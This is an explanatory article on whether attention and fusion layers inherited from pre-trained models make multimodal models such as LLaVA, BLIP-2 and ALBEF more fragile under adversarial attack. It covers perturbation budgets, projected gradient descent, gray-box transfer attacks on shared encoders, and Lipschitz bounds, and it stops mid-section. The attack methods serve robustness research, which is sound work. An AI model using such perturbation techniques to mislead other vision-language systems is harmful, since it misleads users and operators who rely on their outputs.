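# Are attention and fusion layers taken from pre-trained models a weak point under adversarial attack?

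## How multimodal models reuse pre-trained attention layers

A multimodal model is a neural network that handles more than one kind of data, most often images and text. Given a photograph and a question about it, such a model answers in words. Developers rarely train one from scratch, largely because of the cost. Instead, they take a pre-trained vision encoder, which turns an image into lists of numbers, and a pre-trained language model, which generates text, and join the two with a comparatively small set of new layers. *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes training from scratch as often prohibitively expensive.

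An inherited layer is one whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) come from an earlier model, called its parent. Inheritance saves money, but the new model may take on the parent's flaws along with its skills. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) traces the main vulnerability of encoders to inheritance, since small changes devised to fool an ordinary image classifier can also fool the encoder inside a larger model. Attention layers and fusion layers (which combine information from two or more kinds of data) deserve the same scrutiny because they determine how much each part of the input counts towards the answer.

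### Tokens and attention

Nearly all of these parts are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues proposed for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and small square patches in an image. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). ViT-L/14, a widely used vision encoder, divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 16 rows of 16 patches, each 14 pixels wide. It adds one token for the image as a whole, for a total of 257 tokens of 1,024 numbers each.

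Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. For each token, the layer multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors. The query represents what is relevant to the token, the key represents what other tokens can match it on, and the value holds the content it passes on. The layer then takes one token's query and computes its dot product with every key: it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. A large dot product means a good match. Next it divides each of these scores by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A function named softmax turns the scaled scores into attention weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so that all the weights are positive and sum to 1. The output for the token is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.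 With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

If a query has three keys with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the weights must sum to 1, a token can gain weight only if other tokens lose it.

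Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Without the division, typical scores for vectors of length 64 would be around 8 in size, and softmax would give nearly all the weight to one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training stalls in that case because the gradients become extremely small. Each layer of their model ran eight of these attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The transformer adds the result of each step to that step's input instead of replacing it.

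Self-attention takes its queries, keys and values from the same sequence, while cross-attention takes queries from one source and keys and values from another. A cross-attention layer that lets text tokens draw information from image tokens, for example, is a fusion layer. Self-attention can also fuse the two modalities when image and text tokens are in one sequence, and the simplest multimodal models use this method.

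### Three ways to assemble a model

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which joins CLIP's image encoder to the language model Vicuna. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. Vicuna is an open chat model derived from Meta's LLaMA. A connector converts the image encoder's output into vectors of the size that Vicuna takes as input. In the first LLaVA, the connector was a single matrix and the only entirely new part. The developers first trained the connector alone on 595,000 image–caption pairs, keeping the weights of both inherited networks frozen (unchanged). They then trained the connector and Vicuna together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers, with the CLIP encoder still frozen.

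*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the single-matrix connector with a two-layer perceptron and moved to a CLIP encoder for images of 336 by 336 pixels. The connector, which is not inherited from a pre-trained model, processes each image token separately and passes all of them to the language model, Vicuna. Image and text therefore mix in Vicuna's self-attention layers, so LLaVA's fusion layers are inherited from a model trained on text.

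Researchers still use these models, though they are old by the field's standards, because their weights, data and training recipes are public. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) ran its fine-tuning experiments on LLaVA-1.5 and the later LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 for that reason.

*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a more elaborate connector. It keeps both the image encoder and the language model frozen and places a querying transformer, or Q-Former, with 188 million weights between them. The Q-Former starts from 32 learned vectors, which exchange information with one another through self-attention and draw on the image tokens through cross-attention in every other block. Its output is always 32 vectors of 768 numbers, whatever the size of the image. That is less than a tenth as many numbers as a ViT-L/14 encoder supplies in its 257 vectors of 1,024.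 A new linear layer then adapts the 32 vectors to the language model, which takes them in before the text.

Most of the Q-Former's weights, including those that relate its 32 vectors to one another, started as those of BERT, a language model trained on text alone. The cross-attention layers, which read the image, started from random numbers because BERT has no equivalent layers. The Q-Former was then trained on image–text pairs in two rounds, first with only the image encoder attached and then with the language model as well. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats the result as a general template in which a trainable bridge connects two frozen networks.

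Two later models soon reused the Q-Former, the connector that BLIP-2 had introduced. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) started from trained BLIP-2 models and further trained only the Q-Former, which now also took the user's instruction as input. *MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead kept BLIP-2's encoder and Q-Former frozen, attached the language model Vicuna, and trained one new linear layer between the Q-Former and Vicuna. The main training stage took about ten hours on four graphics processors.

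ALBEF is an older design with a separate fusion encoder. In *Align before Fuse*, Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) started the image encoder from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and split a 12-layer BERT in two. The first six layers became the text encoder and the last six became the fusion encoder, where cross-attention in every layer lets the text draw on the image. BERT could supply the self-attention in those last six layers but not the cross-attention. They then trained ALBEF on several million image–text pairs to simultaneously give matching images and texts similar vectors before fusion, predict missing words, and tell matching pairs from mismatched ones.

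| Model | Inherited and frozen | Inherited and trained further | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | CLIP image encoder | Vicuna | Connector |
| BLIP-2 | Image encoder, language model | Q-Former layers from BERT | Q-Former cross-attention, 32 query vectors, linear layer |
| InstructBLIP | Image encoder, language model | Q-Former from BLIP-2 | None |
| MiniGPT-4 | Image encoder, Q-Former, Vicuna | None | Linear layer |
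| ALBEF | None | Image encoder, text encoder, fusion layers from BERT | Fusion cross-attention |

Layers taken from a pre-trained model differ in how closely they still match the original, so a fragile layer did not necessarily inherit its fragility. A frozen layer is numerically identical to the original, so an input that distorts the original layer's output distorts the copy's output too. Fine-tuning changes the weights, sometimes only slightly. In ALBEF, BERT's weights were little more than a starting point for 30 passes over image–text data, so a flaw in the fusion layers may owe more to that training than to BERT.

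Zhang and colleagues point out in their 2025 study of connectors that LLaVA, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 all keep their vision encoders frozen, so anyone can download the weights they use. The same study found Q-Former connectors more fragile than perceptrons.

### Attacks, budgets and access

An adversarial perturbation is a small input change chosen to make a model err. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) gives an early example with ALBEF. When the model was used to classify whether a sentence follows from a picture, changing only the picture switched its output from "entailment" to "contradiction".

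Some limit on the change is essential, since anyone can make a model err by swapping the picture for another. The limit is the budget, written ε. For images it usually caps the change to each pixel value. Brightness in a digital image runs from 0 to 255 in each colour channel, and a budget of 8/255 allows every value to move by at most 8 of those steps, about 3 per cent of the range. It allows all of them to move at once, though, and an image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 such values. For text, a budget can count the words or tokens that an attacker may replace. In symbols, an attacker who only wants a wrong answer looks for the perturbation δ that solves

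maximise L(F(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where x is the original input, F the model, y the correct answer, L the loss (a number that grows as the output moves away from y), and ‖δ‖∞ the largest change to any single value. A targeted attack instead minimises the loss with respect to a particular wrong answer. Budgets vary between studies: the ALBEF experiments used 2/255, and much later work uses 8/255. A success rate means little without the budget beside it.

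Results depend just as much on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and applies it to another, so they don't need the victim's weights or gradients. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes transfer attacks from query-based attacks, in which the attacker sends many inputs to the victim and observes the outputs. Attacks on models with reused parts may not fit neatly into one of these categories. An attacker who has the public CLIP weights but knows nothing about the language model has white-box access only to the CLIP component, a case that researchers call gray-box.

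The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent. The gradient of the loss shows whether making each pixel value slightly brighter or darker would increase the error. An older method uses only the gradient's sign and changes each value by the full budget ε in one step, δ = ε · sign(∇L). Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and reduces any change that exceeds the budget to the allowed limit. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used 20 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

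Suppose a pixel's original brightness is 100 and the budget allows values from 92 to 108. A small random offset and some earlier steps have brought the pixel to 107. If the gradient is positive, a brighter pixel raises the loss, so the method adds 2. The result, 109, is outside the budget, so the projection sets it back to 108. If the gradient is negative, the method subtracts 2 and the pixel goes to 105, which is within the budget. Each update changes every pixel value in the image this way at the same time.

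An attacker can also maximise the distance between the encoder's outputs for the clean and perturbed images, or between the connector's outputs, instead of a loss on the final answer. Researchers use this to test one component at a time. A successful attack of either kind proves a weakness, but neither is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation within the budget, so a better attack might have worked where one failed.

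### Random and systematic error

Models make mistakes even without an attacker, and some mistakes are more serious than others. Suppose a model reads speed limits from photographs of road signs. If it misreads a few signs in a hundred, each in a different way, and usually reads the sign correctly in a second photograph, the errors are random. If one faint pattern makes the model read 30 as 80 in photograph after photograph, however the user words the question, the error is systematic, meaning it recurs in the same form across inputs, prompts or systems. Taking another picture or comparing several models' answers corrects most random errors but is much less effective against systematic ones, particularly if the models share the faulty encoder.

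For models built from earlier ones, the question is whether the attention and fusion layers turn small, well-placed changes into larger errors than the earlier models make under the same attack and budget, and whether those errors are systematic. A successful attack on a multimodal model does not settle this by itself, because similar attacks succeed against CLIP alone.

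## Defining a fair comparison with the single-modality parent

"More fragile than its parent" can mean four things. The whole model may make more errors than the parent under the same attack. One module may magnify a small change more than its neighbours do. An attack computed through a module may do more harm than one that stops just before it. Accuracy under attack may recover once developers replace or retrain a single module. Each meaning needs its own test, and a model can look fragile on one test but not on another.

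### Comparing whole models

The most direct test computes a separate attack on the model and on its parent, with the same task, images and attack budget, and compares their robust accuracy, the share of perturbed inputs that each still gets right. For example, LLaVA and CLIP could both pick a label for a photograph from a fixed list. A lower score for LLaVA would matter to anyone choosing between the two, but it would not show which part caused the difference, because LLaVA adds a connector, a language model and further training all at once.

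For fusion layers, even choosing a task for the comparison is hard. LLaVA's fusion layers come from Vicuna, which cannot process images, so the two models share only text tasks. Researchers could make the same word changes in both models' prompts and check whether LLaVA errs more often with an image present, but this would not test perturbed images.

Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024), in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, compared four multimodal models, including CLIP, with two image classifiers and concluded that the classifiers were more robust. Their attack used evolutionary search to alter a few pixels, relying only on the models' outputs. Changing sixteen pixels, less than 0.02 per cent of the image, fooled one of the multimodal models 99 per cent of the time. But even before the attack, the multimodal models, which matched images to text descriptions,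 classified only 32 to 70 per cent of images correctly, against about 80 per cent for the classifiers, which had been trained on that dataset. Neither classifier was a parent of any of the four multimodal models, all of which are pairs of encoders without fusion layers. Botocan and colleagues suspected that training explained the gap.

Yang, Lin and colleagues came closer to a matched test in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022). Their models combined three inputs, such as video frames, motion and sound, and the attack perturbed only one of them. The three-input model did not necessarily outperform a single-input model under the same attack, even though its other two inputs were clean. However, its fusion parts were small feed-forward or convolutional networks, not attention layers from a language model.

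A proof that fusion can fail cannot replace a comparison with the single-modality parents. *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning* (2022) contains a theorem that, for some sample, an attack on the sound or the picture alone can change a fused network's answer. The theorem requires only one such sample, so it could hold even for a fused model that fails less often than either parent.

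### Measuring the gain of each module

To find where a disturbance grows, researchers can follow it through the model. The gain of a module is the relative change in its output divided by the relative change in its input. For a module f, a clean input x and a perturbed input x′,

gain = (‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖) ÷ (‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖)

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Dividing each change by the size of the clean vector makes pixels comparable with internal vectors on quite different scales. The following numbers are invented.

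| Module | Relative change in input | Relative change in output | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 0.02 | 0.60 | 30 |
| Connector | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.1 |
| Language model | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Whole model | 0.02 | 0.30 | 15 |

The overall gain of 15 is the product of the three gains above it. In this example, the inherited encoder does nearly all the magnifying, the connector passes the disturbance on almost unchanged, and the language model, where image and text mix, more than halves it. Looking only at the overall gain could lead a reader to blame the fusion layers for a weakness already present in the inherited encoder.

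These gains hold for one perturbation of one image and are not worst cases. Suppose the attack targeted the encoder's output. Another perturbation of the same size might change that output by only 0.10, pass through the connector at 0.10, and then grow to 0.50 in the language model. The encoder's gain would fall to 5 and the language model's would rise to 5, for an overall gain of 25. The first attack would have missed this more damaging perturbation because it targeted only the encoder's output. Multiplying the largest gain found for each module can instead overestimate the worst case, since no single perturbation may achieve all of them. Lipschitz bounds address worst cases directly by capping the change for every perturbation near an input.

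Measurements in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) illustrate how much the choice of perturbation matters. The study tests models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, and divides the average deviation in the robot's action by the size of the perturbation. This ratio is not the relative gain defined above, but it behaves similarly. For one model, DeepThinkVLA, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 gave a ratio of 1.84. FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, gave 66.58 at a budget of 2/255 and 8.21 at 32/255. Part of the difference between FGSM and noise comes from size, because the noise was about 25 times as large as the smaller budget. But at 32/255, which is much closer to the noise in size, FGSM's ratio was still more than four times as high.

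A high ratio did not mean great harm, either. DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 86.2 per cent of its runs at 2/255, where the ratio was highest, and in only 25.8 per cent at 32/255. The deviation in its actions roughly doubled while the budget grew sixteenfold, so the ratio fell as the damage rose. Researchers can use gain to locate a change, but they need the final answers to establish whether it matters.

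### Moving the point of attack

Another test compares two attacks on the same model. The first maximises the change in the encoder's output. The second maximises the change in the next module's output, so its gradient passes through that module too. Researchers run the complete model on both perturbed images and count the wrong answers. If the second attack causes more wrong answers at the same budget, it has probably exploited something in the added module that the first did not. The added module can be the connector, as in the attacks of Cao and colleagues, or the fusion layers.

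However, the longer attack could do better even if the added module had no particular weakness, because its objective is closer to the final answer. A weaker result for the longer attack wouldn't prove that the module is robust either, since some modules produce gradients so small that an attack makes little progress.

Zheng, Jiang and Deng (2024), in *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability Regarding Unimodal Models and Vision-Language Pre-training*, attacked ALBEF both before and after its fusion encoder, using ten steps and a budget of 2/255 for both attacks. The attack through the fusion encoder cut accuracy on visual entailment (whether a sentence follows from a picture) from 79.9 to 5.7 per cent. Under the attack on the separate encoders, ALBEF ranked a correct caption first 0.7 per cent of the time, down from 95.9 per cent. Ranking the attacks by these figures would be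 a mistake because guessing succeeds at different rates on the two tasks. Visual entailment has three possible answers, so 5.7 per cent is far below chance, whereas a guess among thousands of captions is almost always wrong.

Their results also show why both attacks need the same kind of objective. On visual entailment, an image attack that only pushed the features away from their original position left accuracy at 42.7 per cent. An attack that steered the features away from the correct answer, with the same model, budget and number of steps, reduced accuracy to 5.7 per cent. The objective alone caused this 37-point difference, but a careless researcher could easily attribute it to a fusion layer.

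### Replacing or retraining one module

If one module causes the fragility, replacing it with a more robust version and keeping everything else fixed should restore accuracy under attack. This test is the only one of the four that changes the suspected cause, and it is the most useful for anyone planning a fix.

Keeping everything else fixed is difficult. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares LLaVA models built on different vision encoders. With the standard CLIP encoder, attacks reduced captioning and question-answering performance almost to zero. The main replacement was a robust encoder of the same size, which was chosen so that size could not explain the difference. But LLaVA's usual two training stages, repeated with each new encoder, also changed the connector and the language model.

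Leaving those parts unchanged creates a different problem, because they were trained to work with vectors like the old encoder's. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), robust encoders trained with category labels did comparatively badly in LLaVA on both clean and perturbed images. The study's method did better, possibly because it kept the new encoder's outputs close to the original CLIP's. Poor results after a replacement may therefore reflect only a mismatch between the new part and the rest of the model.

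*Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, tested CLIP on detecting hateful memes, each a picture with a caption. The study attacked the picture, the text or both, then retrained CLIP's two encoders one at a time on perturbed inputs, keeping the other frozen. The table gives F1 under FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD). F1 combines the share of flagged memes that were hateful with the share of hateful memes that the model flagged.

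| Perturbed input | Retrained encoder | F1, FGSM | F1, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75.00 | 75.00 |
| Image | None | 64.00 | 62.34 |
| Text | None | 63.55 | 62.29 |
| Both | None | 62.60 | 61.12 |
| Both | Vision | 62.12 | 71.76 |
| Both | Language | 64.13 | 70.80 |
| Both | Both | 69.89 | 71.39 |

These scores do not support the study's conclusion that vision is consistently the weaker side. Under both methods, attacking the text lowered F1 slightly more than attacking the image, but the differences, 0.45 and 0.05 points, are too small to interpret without knowing how much F1 varies between training runs. The claim that only retraining both encoders brings complete recovery also fails, because F1 stayed below 75 even then, and retraining the vision encoder alone did slightly better against PGD.

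Freezing one encoder while retraining the other is still a sound design, but recovery after retraining a module shows only that the module is a good place for a repair, not that the weakness began there. In the PGD column, where both inputs were perturbed, F1 rose from 61 to about 71 whichever encoder the researchers retrained. The language encoder could apparently learn to compensate for damage to the image vector, even though that damage originated outside it.

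A stronger experiment would retrain a control model on clean data for the same length of time, recompute the attack against each retrained model, and report any loss of performance on clean inputs. It would also need a way to match the text and image perturbation budgets, because word changes and pixel changes have no common unit. CLIP has no fusion layers, so even with these changes the study would compare two encoders with each other rather than a fusion module with its parent.

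### What else has to match

All four tests can go wrong if the models differ in more than the part under study. Attack strength is the hardest condition to equalise. The same settings can be stronger against one model than another, since 20 steps may be plenty for a small classifier but too few for a model with many layers in sequence. It is safer to keep strengthening the attack on each model until its accuracy stops falling. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) paired several vision encoders in turn with the same language model, and the differences between them shrank under stronger attacks. Attack budgets that are too large also hide differences, because they drive every model's accuracy to zero.

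Sometimes the budgets measure different things. In *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning*, Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues (2021) call fusion a key vulnerability of multimodal models. In a preliminary trial with 100 images and questions, they blacked out parts of each image by hand and fooled the model half the time while altering 7 per cent of the image. PGD fooled it nearly every time but altered 96 per cent. Hiding an object completely is a different intervention from shifting nearly every pixel by a small amount, so the smaller area is not evidence of a weaker fusion layer. The researchers state explicitly that they do not make a direct comparison with single-modality attacks.

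Both models should use the same encoder, with the same weights and image resolution, because resolution determines the number of tokens. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) placed a conspicuous patch of 16 by 16 pixels on images for two versions of the same vision transformer. Both versions classified 82 per cent of clean images correctly. Under the same attack method, accuracy fell to 16.8 per cent for the version with 224-pixel images, where the patch filled one of 196 image tokens, and to 41.7 per cent for the version with 384-pixel images, where it filled one of 576.

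Training data and output measures need the same care. A multimodal model that has been trained on millions of additional captioned images differs from its parent in training data as well as design. The choice of measure can also change which model looks more robust. If the parent falls from 80 to 40 per cent accuracy under attack and the multimodal model falls from 50 to 30, the parent has lost more points and a larger share of its accuracy, yet it still gets more answers right. Testing only on images that both models classify correctly before the attack removes much of this ambiguity. Scores for free-form captions have no obvious equivalent in a classifier.

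### The dispute over vision transformers

A dispute that began in 2021 shows how much these conditions can matter. Several groups reported that vision transformers resisted adversarial perturbations better than convolutional networks, an older image-recognition design that scans a picture with small filters. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) reached that conclusion from 1,000 images in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*. According to *Patch-Fool* (2022), researchers credited attention, reasoning that transformers capture relations across the whole image, while convolutional networks depend on local features that are easier to disturb.

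*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) compared a vision transformer with a version of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Both classified 77.6 per cent of clean images correctly, but under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent for the transformer and 13.2 per cent for the ResNet. However, the transformer had about twice as many weights and was pre-trained on 14 million images, while the ResNet was trained only on the smaller standard set. The attack budget was also tiny, at 0.001 of the brightness range, or about a quarter of one step on the 255-step scale, and at ten times that budget the accuracy of both models fell to zero.

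Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, compared a transformer with 22 million weights and a ResNet-50 with 25 million, both trained on the same images for 100 passes. At a perturbation budget of 0.001, the transformer scored 22.1 per cent and the ResNet 17.8. At 4/255 both scored zero. They then gave both models adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the transformer scored 35.50 per cent and the ResNet 26.41. When they replaced the ResNet's activation function (the simple formula that each unit applies to its input) with the smoother one that transformers use, its score rose to 35.51, so the whole gap had come from the activation function, which is unrelated to attention.

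Patch attacks gave a similar result. Against textured patches covering up to a tenth of the image, the transformer scored 47.7 per cent and the ResNet 19.7. The transformer had been trained on images with pieces of other images pasted in, which helps a model learn to ignore patches. When the ResNet was trained with two of the same augmentation methods, it scored 52.4 per cent.

Training both models the same way can itself be unfair, because a common recipe may suit one design better. Shao and colleagues gave this reason for using separately tuned models, and Bai and colleagues' own results lend it some support. Adversarial training with the usual recipe for convolutional networks cut the transformer's score against 100-step PGD from about 40 to 31.9 per cent, level with the unmodified ResNet. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*,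 made the same objection to earlier comparisons and let each design keep its standard recipe. They found no clear winner, although they studied unfamiliar images and the reliability of confidence estimates, not adversarial attacks. The objection still does not support attention as the explanation, because the ResNet caught up without adopting the transformer's recipe.

The choice of attack could also reverse the ranking. According to *MIMIR* (2023), Bhojanapalli and colleagues found ResNets more robust than transformers of the same size under FGSM but less robust under PGD. Lovisotto and colleagues designed an attack specifically for attention because they had noticed that ordinary gradients mostly bypass the attention weights. With a small patch in the corner of the image, a ResNet-50 kept 49.0 per cent accuracy under the strongest attack they tried on it, while a standard vision transformer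 kept 0.1 per cent. They suggested that earlier work had presumably overestimated robustness. This comparison was not fully matched either, since the ResNet faced no attack tailored to its design and a patch in the centre might have hurt it more. The transformer's accuracy had already dropped to 3.1 per cent without the attention-specific objective, so most of the difference did not depend on that objective.

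No study appears to have compared an inherited fusion module with its parent under the same data, attack and budget. ALBEF would be a reasonable candidate because part of its fusion encoder came from BERT. Researchers could apply perturbations of equal size to the inputs of the inherited layers before and after image–text training, measure how much the layers amplify them, and check the effect on a text task that both versions can perform. The new cross-attention layers would still need a separate control.

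## Calculating how much an attention layer can magnify a small change

A measured gain holds only for the perturbation that produced it. Because attention has an exact formula, researchers can also calculate how a layer responds to any small change and, if the size of its inputs is limited, how large that response can be.

### Two routes through the layer

In symbols, the output for one token is o = Σ aⱼvⱼ, with values vⱼ and attention weights aⱼ. A perturbation can change the values, the weights or both, and the product rule of calculus separates the two effects:

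Δo ≈ Σ aⱼ Δvⱼ + Σ Δaⱼ vⱼ

Here Δ marks a small change. The formula leaves out the product of the two changes, which is negligible when both are small.

The first sum is the value route. With the attention weights fixed, it is linear, so doubling the change in the values doubles the change in the output. It is also a weighted average of the changes in the values, so the output cannot change by more than the value that changes most. A token with 0.5 per cent of the weight passes on only 0.5 per cent of the change in its value.

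The second sum is the route through the attention weights, and it is not linear. Raising a token's score sⱼ raises its own weight at the rate aⱼ(1 − aⱼ) and lowers every other weight aₖ at the rate aⱼaₖ. Putting these rates into the second sum gives

Σ Δaⱼ vⱼ ≈ Σ aⱼ (vⱼ − o) Δsⱼ

A change in score therefore matters most for a token that already has some weight and whose value is far from the current output. The score is q·kⱼ/√d, so it changes when either the query q or the key kⱼ changes. This gives three terms, one each for values, keys and queries. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) derives the same three.

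The earlier example with three keys had scores of 2, 1 and 0 and weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are the single numbers 1, 0 and 4, the output is 1.03. Raising the third value by 0.1 raises the output by 0.009, while raising the third score by 0.1 raises it by 0.028. If the third value were 40 instead of 4, raising it by 0.1 would still add 0.009, but raising the score by 0.1 would add 0.34. The effect of a score change grows with the distance between the values, and the attention formula doesn't limit that distance.

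In a fusion layer where text supplies the queries and an image supplies the keys and values, perturbing the image at first changes only the keys and values. The queries change in later layers, after the perturbation has partly spread to the text tokens.

### How softmax responds to a rising score

A vision transformer that cuts a 224-pixel image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels has 197 tokens, 196 for the patches and one for the whole image. If all 197 keys match a query equally well, each gets 1/197 of the weight, or about 0.5 per cent. If one key's score then rises by s and the others stay the same, its weight becomes a = eˢ/(eˢ + 196). The slope in the table, a(1 − a), is the rate at which this weight grows as the score rises.

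| Rise in score | Weight of that key | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.013 |
| 3 | 9.3% | 0.084 |
| 5.28 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 7 | 85% | 0.129 |
| 9.87 | 99% | 0.010 |

At the start, the slope is about a fiftieth of its peak. When a is close to zero, 1 − a is close to 1, so the slope is almost equal to the tiny weight. The first steps of an attack that follows the gradient therefore barely change this weight, although a larger change in the same direction would give one key half of the total. This may partly explain Lovisotto and colleagues' observation that ordinary gradients mostly bypass the attention weights. The slope is small again at 99 per cent, so a small change in score does little to undo the capture.

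A rise of 5.28 is large for a small perturbation to cause. If queries and keys have 64 numbers of typical size 1, each vector is about 8 units long. To raise the scaled score by 5.28 without changing the query, the key has to move at least 5.28 units, about two-thirds of its length. A faint change in the pixels can do this only if earlier layers magnify it.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proved that attention weights never change by more than half as much as the scores, whereas earlier work had usually assumed a limit of 1. When changes are measured by Euclidean length, the ratio approaches one half only when two tokens each hold nearly half the weight. If a change passing through softmax is magnified, the magnification must therefore come from the calculations before it, which turn tokens into scores, or those after it, which turn weights into outputs.

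### Why dot-product attention has no global limit

A function has a Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. A global constant holds for all inputs, and a local one holds near a particular input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product attention has no global constant, so there is no limit, across all inputs, on how much it can magnify a small change.

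The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and the weight matrices leave it unchanged. Suppose the tokens are 0, 10 and −10. The first token's query is 0, so its dot product with every key is 0. All three weights are therefore one third, and the output is the tokens' average, 0. If the first token rises to 0.001, its score becomes 0.01 with the second token and −0.01 with the third, so some weight moves from −10 to 10. The output rises to about 0.067, which is 67 times the change in the input.

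The variance of the three tokens, 66.7, accounts for nearly all of that factor. If the other two tokens were 100 and −100, the variance would be 100 times as large and the factor would be about 6,700. Tokens can be any size in principle, so the factor has no limit. Kim and colleagues warn that this combination of tokens near zero and very large tokens may also make training unstable.

They proposed an alternative that scores each key by its negative squared distance from the query. In the example, the token at 0 would then have a score of 0 with itself and −100 with each of the others, so the distant tokens would get almost no weight and their size would hardly matter. This version does have a Lipschitz constant for any given number of tokens if queries and keys share one matrix.

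The proven limit still grows in proportion to √n · log n, where n is the number of tokens, a drawback that the review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) also notes. A more basic obstacle for models built from existing parts is that their query and key matrices are separate and were fitted to dot products, so developers could not switch to distances without retraining.

### Limits for inputs of bounded size

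Trained transformers do not receive tokens of unlimited size, because they normalise tokens before attention. Castin and colleagues assumed that no token is longer than some radius R and proved that

L ≤ √3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

Here V is the value matrix, A combines the query and key matrices, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. With the weights and R fixed, the limit grows in proportion to √n. They also proved that some inputs reach this rate of growth at the sequence lengths used in practice.

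A change can grow by a factor of √n if every token gives all its weight to the same token. If the value of that token moves by a distance δ, all n outputs move by δ, and their combined change has length δ√n, which is 24δ for 576 tokens. This growth comes from the value route and measures how widely the layer spreads a change, since no single output moves further than δ.

It also requires the perturbation to be concentrated in one token, but an attack with a per-pixel budget can alter every token at once. If all the values move by δ, the combined input change is already δ√n and the ratio falls to 1.

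Castin and colleagues measured local Lipschitz constants in BERT's attention layers on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. The constants grew roughly as n^(1/4), more slowly than the √n growth produced by token sequences constructed to be difficult for the layer. In pre-trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, growth could exceed √n, apparently because the model's normalised tokens tended to change in size with the length of the passage.

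LLaVA-1.5's encoder cuts a 336-pixel image into 576 patches. Doubling the image's height and width gives 2,304 patches, four times as many, so the worst-case limit doubles (√4 = 2). At the rate measured on text, the increase would be a factor of 4^(1/4), about 1.41.

The factor of 2 also holds for images because the theorem applies to any vectors within the radius. The factor of 1.41 is only a guess for images, because it extends a trend from short passages of text to image sequences more than 20 times as long, and Castin and colleagues made no measurements on images. More tokens can even help a model resist an attack, as they did against Lovisotto and colleagues' patches.

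The formula also shows how an unchanged layer can behave differently in a new model. MiniGPT-4 keeps Vicuna frozen, so V and A are the same as in the parent. Normalisation keeps R the same too, so only n changes. Adding MiniGPT-4's 32 image vectors to a 24-token question makes a sequence of 56, which raises the worst-case limit by a factor of about 1.5. With 576 image tokens, the sequence would have 600 tokens and the factor would be about 5. (In language models each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, but the √n rule still holds.) Both factors apply to the worst-case limit, so they don't show whether the multimodal model is more fragile in practice.

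### Where the attention goes

These limits ignore how the layer distributes its attention. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, proved a local limit with a separate term for each route:

L ≤ ‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖m)

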